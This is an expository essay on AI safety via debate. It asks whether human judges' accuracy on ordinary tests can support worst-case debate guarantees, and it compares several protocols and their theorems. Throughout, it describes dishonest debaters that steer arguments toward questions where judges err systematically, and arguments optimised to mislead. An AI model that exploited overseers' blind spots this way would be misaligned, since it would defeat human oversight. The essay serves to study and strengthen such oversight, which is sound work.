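# Can average-case tests of human judges support worst-case guarantees for AI debate?

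## Debate, its judge and the question of guarantees

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides which one wins, and the winner receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which studies how people with limited skill and time can give accurate feedback to more knowledgeable AI systems.

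Language models are usually trained by having people compare a model's answers, then pushing the model towards the ones they prefer. This becomes a problem when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because training then rewards whatever looks good to them. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for finding flaws in the model's answer.

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the 2018 proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. The hope is that training ends with two truthful debaters because lies lose. For experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if the honest one beats every liar, honesty is the best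 strategy. In this literature, a "dishonest" debater is one that argues for the wrong answer, whatever its motives.

### From a long program to one line

Suppose a 4,096-line program runs once from top to bottom. It processes a customer's sign-up form, then writes a piece of text called `note` to a log file that many employees can read. A judge must decide whether `note` contains the customer's password, but has no time to read the whole program. Two debaters, conventionally named Alice and Bob, disagree about the answer. Alice says it doesn't, and Bob says it does.

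Both agree that `note` is empty at the start. Alice must now say what it contains at the halfway point, and she says that it still holds no password. If her answer about the end is false, one of the two halves must contain a line that puts a password in, and Bob names the half. Alice then describes `note` at the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and after twelve choices a single line remains. According to Alice, `note` held no password before this line and holds none after it. Bob replies that this is the line that adds one. The judge sees

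`note = note + form[3]`

along with the order of the fields in the form: name, e-mail, phone number, password, city. Nothing in the other 4,095 lines matters any more.

This kind of debate is recursive because it repeats the same step on smaller and smaller parts. It ends with a small claim, called the leaf question, which the judge answers directly. Irving and colleagues describe the same halving for a count of prime numbers. One debater states how many primes lie in a range, the other says which half of the range has a false count, and they continue until the judge has one number to test.

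Other protocols reach the leaf differently. In one protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the entire chain of reasoning, the other points to the location of a supposed mistake, and only that location is checked. The paper's motivating case is a legal contract drafted by a model, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert could read every draft that training produces. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also uses human judgement in its final round.

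### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the hope with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can have two copies of the program play out the rest of the game and then count the score. Whether the move was good depends on the whole tree of possible games. One game between two strong players is evidence about that tree, since either player would have taken a better branch if there had been one. Similarly, if Bob is good at finding leaks and still ends on a harmless line, that is evidence about all the lines the judge never read.

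The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that called for psychological experiments on debate, adds a reason to think people could serve as judges, which is that they can often follow and check arguments they could never have come up with themselves. But the essay also describes debate as an amplifier. It may improve a judge's answers if the judge gives up a bias once someone points it out, but if the judge welcomes statements that confirm the bias, debaters will learn to supply them.

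Unlike Go's scoring rule, a debate's judge can make mistakes, so the analogy fails here. In many programming languages, numbering starts at zero, so `form[3]` is the fourth field, the password. A judge who counts from one thinks it is the phone number and awards the debate to Alice. Bob has picked the right line out of 4,096 and can explain the numbering, but Alice can contradict him with equal confidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

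The same habit can also make the judge reject a safe program. Suppose that the program is safe, that Alice is the honest debater, and that one line reads `note = note + form[4]`, which adds the customer's city. Bob can choose halves so that the debate ends at that line, and a judge who counts from one will think it adds the password. Bob can win this way even if the judge would read every other line correctly.

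### What the proofs promise

Theorists state the hope about honesty as two properties of a debate protocol. Completeness means that an honest debater can win when right, and soundness that a dishonest debater cannot reliably win when wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this exact with two numbers, *c* and *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* below it:

- Completeness: if Alice's claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c* against every possible opponent.
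- Soundness: if Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob holds every possible opponent to a probability of winning of at most *s*.

"Every possible opponent" includes opponents with unlimited computing power, while the honest debater has only a realistic amount. In the example, the misreading of `form[4]` breaks completeness and the misreading of `form[3]` breaks soundness. Both properties are worst-case guarantees, meaning that they hold for every case (here, every question and argument) in a stated class, including cases that an adversary picks.

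In proofs, theorists replace the human judge with a human-judgement oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each question. In the simplest version, the same question always gets the same answer. In the stochastic version, each answer is an independent random draw, so the oracle might return "yes" to a particular question three times out of four. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), writes the oracle as *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, a function that takes a question from the set *X* and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers *Y*. The function has no separate input for arguments, so if a remark by Alice changes how people read a line, the line with the remark and the line without it must count as two different questions.

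The theorems differ in how much the oracle may err. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory models judges as limited but free of error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice.

### Random and systematic error

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces random error, which varies independently each time the question is asked. For example, if a judge answers a leaf question correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent lapses of attention, the majority of five answers is right about 94% of the time.

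Systematic error recurs whenever the same question or kind of argument comes up. If the habit of counting from one lowers the judge's accuracy to 20% on `form[3]`, the majority of five judgments is right only about 6% of the time, so repetition makes the result less accurate. Asking five different people helps only if most of them know that the numbering starts at zero. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists several sources of systematic error in human feedback, including prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

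The distinction determines which errors a designer has to worry about. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They expect random errors to average out during training and treat only systematic errors as a threat.

### Three things an average can be taken over

A reported figure such as "judges were right 90% of the time" usually averages over the questions debated, the arguments the debaters offered, and the variation in a judge's answers when asked the same question again, though it may average over only some of these.

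An invented example shows what such a figure can hide. A research team has 100 leaf questions about code and ten styles of arguing for the wrong answer. Every style fits every question, so there are 1,000 pairings. On 999 of them, the judge is right 99% of the time and its errors are random. But the judge is right only 5% of the time when the `form[3]` question is paired with a confident remark that the third field in the list is the phone number.

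| What varies | What stays fixed | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The damaging style of argument | 98.1% |
| The style of argument | The `form[3]` question | 89.6% |
| Repeated askings | Any one of the 999 ordinary pairings | 99.0% |
| All of these, at random | Nothing | 98.9% |
| Repeated askings | The pairing an adversary picks | 5.0% |

The first four figures would look respectable in a report. Even on the worst question, the judge is right nine times in ten when the style of argument is chosen at random. But a dishonest debater has no reason to choose at random, and one that knows this judge will always argue in the style that leads to the result in the last row.

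The definitions of completeness and soundness contain a probability, so they average over the judge's random variability, which asking the judge repeatedly can make harmless. They do not average over questions or arguments. An average-case guarantee holds on average over a distribution, and is of little use until someone names that distribution. In the fourth row, it is the uniform distribution over 1,000 pairings, which no debater trained to win would follow.

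The two most important distributions are the natural and the induced. The natural distribution is the questions and arguments judges would see if none were selected to mislead them. The induced distribution is what they see once training has taught the debaters to win. The UK AISI post warns that the two can be extremely different, because debaters might steer most of their leaf questions into the small fraction of the natural distribution where people make mistakes. A low error rate on the natural distribution therefore does not establish safety.

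This steering doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. A debater's reward rises whenever the judge errs in its favour, so training acts as a search for pairings like the one in the last row. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same worry about safety research written by AI systems, that optimisation will concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

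The search can also produce misleading arguments made only of true statements. Irving and colleagues built a small demonstration in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters then chose the pixels instead. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose true pixels that would mislead the judge. An argument selected or trained for its power to mislead is an optimised argument, whether or not each part of it is true.

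### What connects the two?

When a study reports that people judged most debates correctly, its accuracy figure is an average over the questions the researchers chose, the arguments their debaters happened to produce, and the people they recruited. A proof that honesty wins depends on how the judge responds to any argument a dishonest debater might make. The same judge can score 98.9% on the first measure and 5% on the second, so the study's figure does not by itself support the proof's assumption.

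Buhl and colleagues explicitly assume good human input in their safety argument, meaning that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". Testing judges on a different distribution may be informative, but applying the results to the relevant one requires a further argument.

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues conclude that "whether humans are sufficient judges is an empirical question". They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. They expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. They add that a successful lie could be disastrous, whereas a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance does no harm.

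Although the question is empirical, not every experiment will answer it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that once the judge is fixed, the debaters who matter are not a random sample, because training selects those that help the judge or exploit the judge's weaknesses. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters might show honesty winning even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. The essay suggests letting debaters train against each other and keeping the ones who win most often, but concedes that there might still be a better strategy for lying that nobody in the experiment had found.

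## What each debate theorem assumes about the judge

Designing a test of human judges requires knowing what the relevant proof assumes about them. Several debate theorems assume a judge who is right about every question, one allows answers that vary at random, and two newer proposals allow a limited share of wrong answers. A reader can identify each proof's assumption by checking where the protocol consults the oracle and how the proof defines a right answer.

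### A judge who makes no mistakes

In their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with *H*, an algorithm that reads a statement and returns true or false. *H* must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of what it reads. The debaters have unlimited computing power. For a yes-or-no question *q*, the protocol has three steps:

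1. Alice, who argues for "yes", makes a statement *x*₀.
2. Bob, who argues for "no", replies with *x*₁, and they alternate up to a fixed number of turns.
3. The judge evaluates *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …). Alice wins if the result is true.

Alice can force a win exactly when she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on to the end, where *H* returns true. In symbols, this is ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …). More turns let a judge of the same ability settle harder questions. With no statements, the judge can answer only what *H* can work out alone, while one statement lets the judge check a solution that somebody else has found. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.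 Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one example. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer.

A theorist may choose *H* to suit the problem, but a developer has to use human judges. Suppose Alice makes a true claim, Bob has a thousand possible replies, and the judge would correctly reject 999 of them. An optimal Bob uses the remaining one, so Alice loses unless she has another opening to which Bob has no such reply. A single wrong verdict can therefore invalidate the guarantee.

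The judge may be wrong earlier in the debate, though. In an example about where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might feel certain after any of these statements and change sides after the next. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The theorem therefore depends on the judge's verdict on the last position of a well-played debate, which a test that asks people for their opinion halfway through doesn't measure.

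### A judge whose answers vary

No real debater has unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as doing the task once, and the number of questions the judge answers doesn't grow with the length of the task. In the simplest version, one debater writes out the whole chain of reasoning and the other points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins this version, assuming that the oracle answers the disputed step correctly and identically every time.

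Their stochastic version allows for people who disagree. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a written plan, and some of its steps call for judgement, such as leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice claims that the plan, carried out with human judgement, ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. Bob disputes this.
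2. At each step, Alice states the probability that the outcome is "yes". For a step that calls for judgement, this is the share of people who would say "yes".
3. The debaters each supply a random number, neither seeing the other's, and the two numbers together produce a draw that neither can bias. This draw and Alice's probability settle the outcome of the step.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step and object to Alice's probability.
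5. If he does, the verifier puts that one question to the judge many times. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her probability, and wins otherwise. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step decides.

The guarantee is completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so an honest debater on the right side wins at least 60% of debates. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this share.

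The theorem also requires the plan to be *K*-Lipschitz, because small inaccuracies in Alice's probabilities can add up over thousands of steps. This means that if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" must change by less than *K*δ. Suppose a plan asks 100 questions and ends in "yes" only if all the answers are "yes". It always ends in "yes" if every answer is certain to be "yes", but only 37% of the time if each answer is "yes" with probability 99%. A change of one percentage point on each question changes the probability of the final "yes" by 63 points, so *K* is at least 63. A plan that picks one of the 100 questions at random and adopts its answer needs a *K* of only about 1.

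The judge's work grows with the square of *K*, and the constants in the proof are large. Even with *K* = 1, the verifier has to detect a gap of 1/600 and collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Theorists call this number constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the plan. The protocol would be impractical with these figures, but they show how heavily the proof relies on repetition.

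Repeating a question helps only if the answers are independent. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with the explicit assumption that answers are independent even when the same question is repeated. But a person asked twice remembers the first answer, and people who took the same statistics course may make the same mistakes.

Even with independent answers, the verifier learns only what share of people say "yes", and that share may not reflect the truth. Suppose a caffeine study is sound but has an unusual design, and three people in four would call it flawed. In this protocol, Alice is honest if she predicts the raters correctly, so her honest report is 75%. If she reports 5% because the study is sound, Bob objects, the raters back him, and she loses.

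The Lipschitz condition provides some protection against systematic error if the error is small on every question. If people's answers differ from an ideal judge's by at most one percentage point on every question and *K* is 5, the result shifts by less than five points. But δ is the largest difference on any question. In the password-leak example, the habit of counting from one cut the judge's accuracy on `form[3]` to 20%. This puts δ at 0.8, which makes the bound useless even if the judge answers every other question perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pose as an open problem whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on either a small arbitrary subset of questions or a random one.

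Holland and colleagues find another difference between the oracle and a person. Small biases in Alice's stated probabilities need not change who wins, so she can use them to tell the judge things unrelated to the question. The amount of information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. This doesn't affect the oracle's later answers because it has no memory, but a person who has read ten slanted steps may well read the eleventh differently.

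### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the full argument. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only one branch, but a dishonest debater can then build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the flaw.

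1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob states a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. A trusted random draw from it, put through the rule, gives a provisional answer to the claim. Alice gains if that answer departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other.
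4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
5. At the bottom, the human judge answers the leaf question. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between this answer and Bob's probability.

Suppose that exactly one of *q* subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only about 1/*q*, or about 1/*q*² if she hides the flaw the same way again in the next round. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding it.

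An honest Alice is at risk if Bob can be slightly wrong about every subclaim but badly wrong about the conclusion, so her argument must be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Seventeen of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each of the 66 has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, this happens about once in 5,000 cases. But if a random 17 of the 66 are wrong together in 39% of cases, and none are wrong in the rest, each paper still has a 10% chance of being wrong and the majority is overturned 39% of the time. That is the highest rate possible when each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, and it gives a ρ of just under 4. If only 50 of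 the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50.

According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is, given the answers to others), which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is by itself). Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper as authors, found and fixed the error. Anyone citing the theorem should check which version they have.

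In the corrected version, Theorem 6.1 compares payoffs. *d* stands for the number of levels.

- Completeness: suppose that, on all but a share γ of questions, Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up, and that her argument is stable on all but a share γ. Then she has an honest strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most her share of correct answers divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term. He needs moderately more computing power than she does, provided that *q* stays small.

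Theorem 6.2 applies this result to training. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response to it (a Stackelberg game). Once neither can gain appreciably by changing strategy, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is more than 95%. The conditions are demanding, though, because solvability and stability can each fail on at most one question in 25,600.

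These shares are measured over μ, the distribution from which a developer draws debate questions. The theorem doesn't specify which questions make up the remaining 5%. The human judge appears only in the last round, where the reward is largest. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 they rise from 1/64 at the top to 1 for the leaf question.

### A guarantee for each question

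Chen, Li and Xun, together with Brown-Cohen, have since removed the average over questions. The protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handles the same class of problems and is simpler to run:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the claim into *q* subclaims and states an answer to each. The agreed rule must turn these into the answer she has just given, or she loses.
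3. Bob calculates how sensitive the rule is to errors in her answers. If the result exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the leaf question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

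With 66 of 99 papers in favour, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support the claim, so Bob can pick one at random and find an unsupportive paper with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%, without knowing which ones they are. A decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ, so both protocols cover the same problems.

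Li and colleagues prove completeness in Theorem 4.1, which guarantees that Alice wins every time by being honest if she can solve the subclaims and keep the sensitivity within ρ. They then prove soundness in Theorem 4.2, so a wrong claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever Alice does. To prove this, they show that if Alice's answer at some level is wrong but her subclaims imply it, the subclaims she has answered wrongly form a sensitive block. The weights in this block add up to at least 1 and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrongly answered subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. With probability at least 1/ρᵈ, he picks a wrong answer at all *d* levels, and the last one contradicts the oracle.

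This is a worst-case guarantee over questions. It holds for every question that has a suitable decomposition, whereas in prover-estimator debate honesty could fail on a few questions. Bob also no longer needs to tailor his strategy to Alice's, because a single strategy works against every Alice.

The savings depend on the argument. Three levels of 99 subclaims give 970,299 leaf questions, yet with ρ = 4 a run catches a liar with probability at least 1/64. But in the password example, each claim splits into two halves and holds only if both do, so ρ is 2. After 12 levels, the probability of catching a liar is 1/4,096, the same as if Bob picked a line at random. He could do better in the earlier version only because he knew which half contained the leak.

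Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the leaf questions are all different, a checker that must be right with probability 99% needs at least 0.98ρᵈ answers from the judge. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is at least 63 answers.

### What "average-case" and "worst-case" refer to

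Moving from an average-case theorem to a worst-case one makes no progress on the problem of misled judges, because in both papers these terms describe the questions the debaters argue about. The theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* guarantees correct answers on most questions drawn from μ, and Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees them on each question. Neither theorem addresses how often the judge is wrong.

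Neither theorem allows for a mistaken judge, because both define the right answer to a leaf question as whatever the oracle returns, and the right answer to every larger claim by combining those answers. The completeness proof in Li and colleagues' paper explicitly relies on this: at the last level, "the oracle agrees with Alice".

Suppose that everyone who might serve as judge misreads `form[3]`. The oracle then returns the answer that the line adds no password. That answer is correct by definition, so "no password in the log" is the correct answer for the whole program. Alice gives this answer and wins every run. Completeness and soundness hold for this question, as for every other, even though the password is in the log.

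The same goes for a safeguard that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes. Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't produce a stable argument that she knows to be correct, so a developer can watch for this during training. But the payoff depends on the judge's answers. If the judge wrongly accepts a leaf, Alice gets the same payoff as she would for a true one, and the developer sees nothing unusual. The paper's list of future work includes protocols that reduce the harm from systematic human error.

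To use either theorem, a developer must therefore show separately that the judge correctly answers the leaf questions that come up. A test on questions drawn from μ wouldn't show this, because μ is a distribution over the original questions, such as "Is this program safe?", and the debaters decide which leaf questions those lead to.

### Room for some wrong answers

Two other proposals do leave room for wrong answers, each measuring the permitted share in its own way.

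Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do away with the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able systems and an incentive for one of them to be truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their starting point is a fixed computation that puts a long list of questions to the judge and combines the answers into one result. A single AI system, the prover, claims to have carried it out. In outline:

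1. The prover works through the computation and commits to its list of questions and answers by sending a checksum, a short summary that makes it hard to change the list afterwards.
2. The prover and the verifier exchange messages in which the prover argues that the list leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier asks to see a few entries of the list, chosen at random.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the judge and compares the answers. The prover must also prove that they are the questions the computation called for.

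Spot checks can miss a few false entries, so the computation must be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same on any input even if up to an ε-fraction of the answers change. Without such a condition, the task is impossible in general, because the verifier would have to check every answer if the result depended on all of them. In the version secure against provers with realistic computing power, the judge answers a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, however long the list is.

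Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is prone to error. The permitted errors may be random or systematic and may fall anywhere on the list. But the judge's mistakes and the prover's lies count toward the same limit. If a computation tolerates 10% wrong answers and the judge gets 4% wrong, false entries that the spot checks miss can make up at most 6%.

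The ε-fraction is a share of the questions asked in one computation. A judge who is wrong on 1% of questions about code in general might be wrong on a third of the questions about a program that handles sign-up forms. An evaluator who relies on this result should therefore report the error rate for each computation separately and look at the highest. Since the computation is fixed in advance, the prover can't choose convenient questions as a debater can, but a system that wrote the program under review has already influenced the questions. A plain majority vote also isn't robust on every input. With 99 papers, it tolerates 16 changed answers if 66 papers are in favour, but none if 50 are.

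The other proposal keeps both debaters. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ, a stated distribution over the questions that go to the judge. He also assumes that nobody knows which answers are wrong. He then gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, an extra power he calls Bob rejection. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most an ε-fraction of questions under μ. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any he likes.

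This works because an honest Bob can use his allowance to correct the judge's actual mistakes. If he knows that people misread `form[3]`, he marks such questions and substitutes the right answer, and Alice's false claim fails. A dishonest Bob can instead overwrite correct answers. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. If the judge's own mistakes also count against her, a true argument may have to survive twice that fraction.

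Many true claims lack such an argument. In the password example, the program is safe only if all 4,096 lines are harmless. If Bob may overwrite the answer about a single line, Alice loses the debate about every safe program. She would need a different argument, such as one that rests on several independent checks of each line.

A classifier over all possible questions is too large to write down, so Irving proposes using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide whether to mark each question. The verifier draws questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard. Irving also says it's less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

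The choice of μ matters as much as ε does, since errors that are rare in the natural distribution may be common in the induced one. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai raised two more objections. The first is that nobody can measure ε by experiment on questions whose true answers are unknown. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could supply better answers in some cases. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until it starts to hinder useful work and then lower it a little, an approach he called not amazing. Dai's second objection is that if μ is very broad, all the questions relevant to a particular debate may make up less than an ε-fraction of it. Bob could then overwrite every answer that matters, and Alice couldn't win unless she had a proof that didn't need the judge. Irving replied only about how to set ε, so he did not answer this objection.

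### How often to repeat a debate

A numerical example shows the difference between random and systematic error. Suppose a developer runs the protocol of Li and colleagues with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. A dishonest Alice loses each run with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. She wins all *n* runs with probability at most (63/64)ⁿ, which drops below 1% at *n* = 293. If the oracle never errs, an honest Alice never loses, so the developer can run the debate 293 times and reject the claim if Alice loses even once.

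If the judge makes random errors on 2% of leaf questions, an honest Alice wins all 293 runs with probability 0.98²⁹³, or about 0.3%. She almost always loses at least one run, so the simple rule rejects nearly every true claim.

The developer has to count losses instead. An honest Alice loses 2% of runs. A dishonest one reaches a false leaf in, on average, at least one in 64 runs and loses 98% of those. She also loses 2% of the other runs through the judge's errors, so her overall loss rate is at least 3.5%. Over 293 runs, an honest Alice is expected to lose about six and a dishonest one at least ten, which isn't enough of a difference to tell them apart reliably. Keeping the risk of a wrong conclusion at about 1% in each direction takes roughly 2,500 runs.

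Asking five people each leaf question and taking the majority answer takes fewer judgements. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. An honest Alice then survives all 293 runs about 98% of the time, so the original rule works again, with a total of 1,465 judgements.

None of this helps against systematic errors that a liar can steer the debate towards. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 66 of 99 subclaims are true, when 49 are. She has to defend 17 false subclaims, each resting on 17 false ones at the next level, and each of those on 17 false leaves. That is 17³ = 4,913 false leaves out of 99³ = 970,299, or about 0.5%. If people consistently accept those leaves, every path Bob could take ends at a leaf the judge accepts, so he never catches the lie, however many times the debate is run.

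Stability provides some protection, since Alice needs more than the single misjudged line that was enough in the password example. But a judge who is wrong on 2% of leaves makes about four times as many errors as she needs. Whether she can exploit them depends on where they are and how freely she can choose her subclaims, which the 2% figure doesn't measure.

An honest debater can also lose because of the judge's errors. The completeness theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins against any Bob, including one who ignores the prescribed probabilities and steers every run to the same leaf. If people consistently misjudge even one leaf in his favour, he can win all 293 runs this way. A developer could prevent this by having a trusted random number generator pick the subclaims, since an honest Bob only follows a formula when picking them.

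### The guarantees compared

In the following table, "none" means that a single wrong answer from the judge can decide a debate wrongly.

| Result | Guarantee over questions | Random error tolerated | Systematic error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with unbounded debaters (2018) | Every question, with optimal play | None | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | Every question | None | None |
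| Doubly-efficient debate, stochastic oracle | Every question, if the plan is *K*-Lipschitz | Yes, if repeated answers are independent | Only a small shift on every question: a shift of δ moves the result by less than *K*δ |
| Prover-estimator debate (corrected July 2026) | Average over a stated distribution of debated questions | None; the oracle gives fixed answers | None |
| Fractional-block-sensitivity debate (2026) | Every question with a suitable decomposition | None in the theorem; a majority of independent answers can reduce it | None |
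| Single-prover proofs (2026) | Every input to an ε-robust computation | Up to an ε-fraction of the answers in that computation, shared with the prover's undetected lies | The same ε-fraction |
| Bob rejection (2025) | Every question with an argument that survives the errors, for unbounded debaters | Left to repeated sampling | Up to an ε-fraction of judge questions under a stated distribution |

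## What a test on ordinary arguments can bound

An ordinary test measures how often a judge errs when nobody has chosen the arguments to mislead. Under certain conditions, an inequality converts that error rate into an upper limit on the judge's error rate in debates between trained systems.

### The reweighting bound

Let a case *x* be everything the judge sees when making one decision, including the question, the argument and any earlier statements. Write *e*(*x*) for the probability that the judge gets the case wrong, P(*x*) for how often the case comes up in the test, and Q(*x*) for how often it comes up once the debaters have learned to win. The error rate in the test is

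ε = Σ P(*x*) *e*(*x*).

Now suppose that no case is more than *C* times as likely under Q as under P, so that Q(*x*) ≤ *C* P(*x*) for every *x*. Then

error rate under Q = Σ Q(*x*) *e*(*x*) ≤ Σ *C* P(*x*) *e*(*x*) = *C*ε.

A judge who errs on 2% of test cases therefore errs on at most 10% of the debaters' cases if *C* is 5. If *C* is 50 or more, the limit is 100%, so the test gives no protection.

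For example, suppose that 90% of the leaf questions in a test are about a program's logic and 10% are about numbering, like the `form[3]` question. Judges get 1% of the logic questions and 11% of the numbering questions wrong, or 2% overall. Trained debaters steer debates towards numbering until it accounts for 80% of leaf questions, eight times its share of the test. The bound allows an error rate of up to 16%, but the actual rate is 9% (80% of 11% plus 20% of 1%). A researcher who knows both sets of frequencies can calculate this rate by weighting each test result by Q(*x*)/P(*x*), a method called importance weighting.

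Both calculations assume that only the frequencies change and that judges are as accurate on each case as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the standard definition. In the example, this means judges still get 11% of numbering questions wrong after training. But debaters who gain from errors will look for the most confusing numbering questions, which may push the error rate well above 11%. Calculations that use broad categories can miss this selection within a category.

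The judge's condition can change too. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A volunteer who judges five debates in an afternoon may be more accurate than an employee on the two-hundredth debate of the week, even if both read the same words. The bound applies only if the test reproduces such conditions.

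If the debaters produce a case that could never have appeared in the test, there is no finite *C*, because Q(*x*) is positive and P(*x*) is zero. No one can improve on the bound without knowing where the errors are. *When to use quantilization* explains why: if a strategy heavily favours some options, an adversary can put all the losses on those options. Similarly, the 2% of cases that a judge gets wrong may be the ones that debaters produce *C* times as often as the test does.

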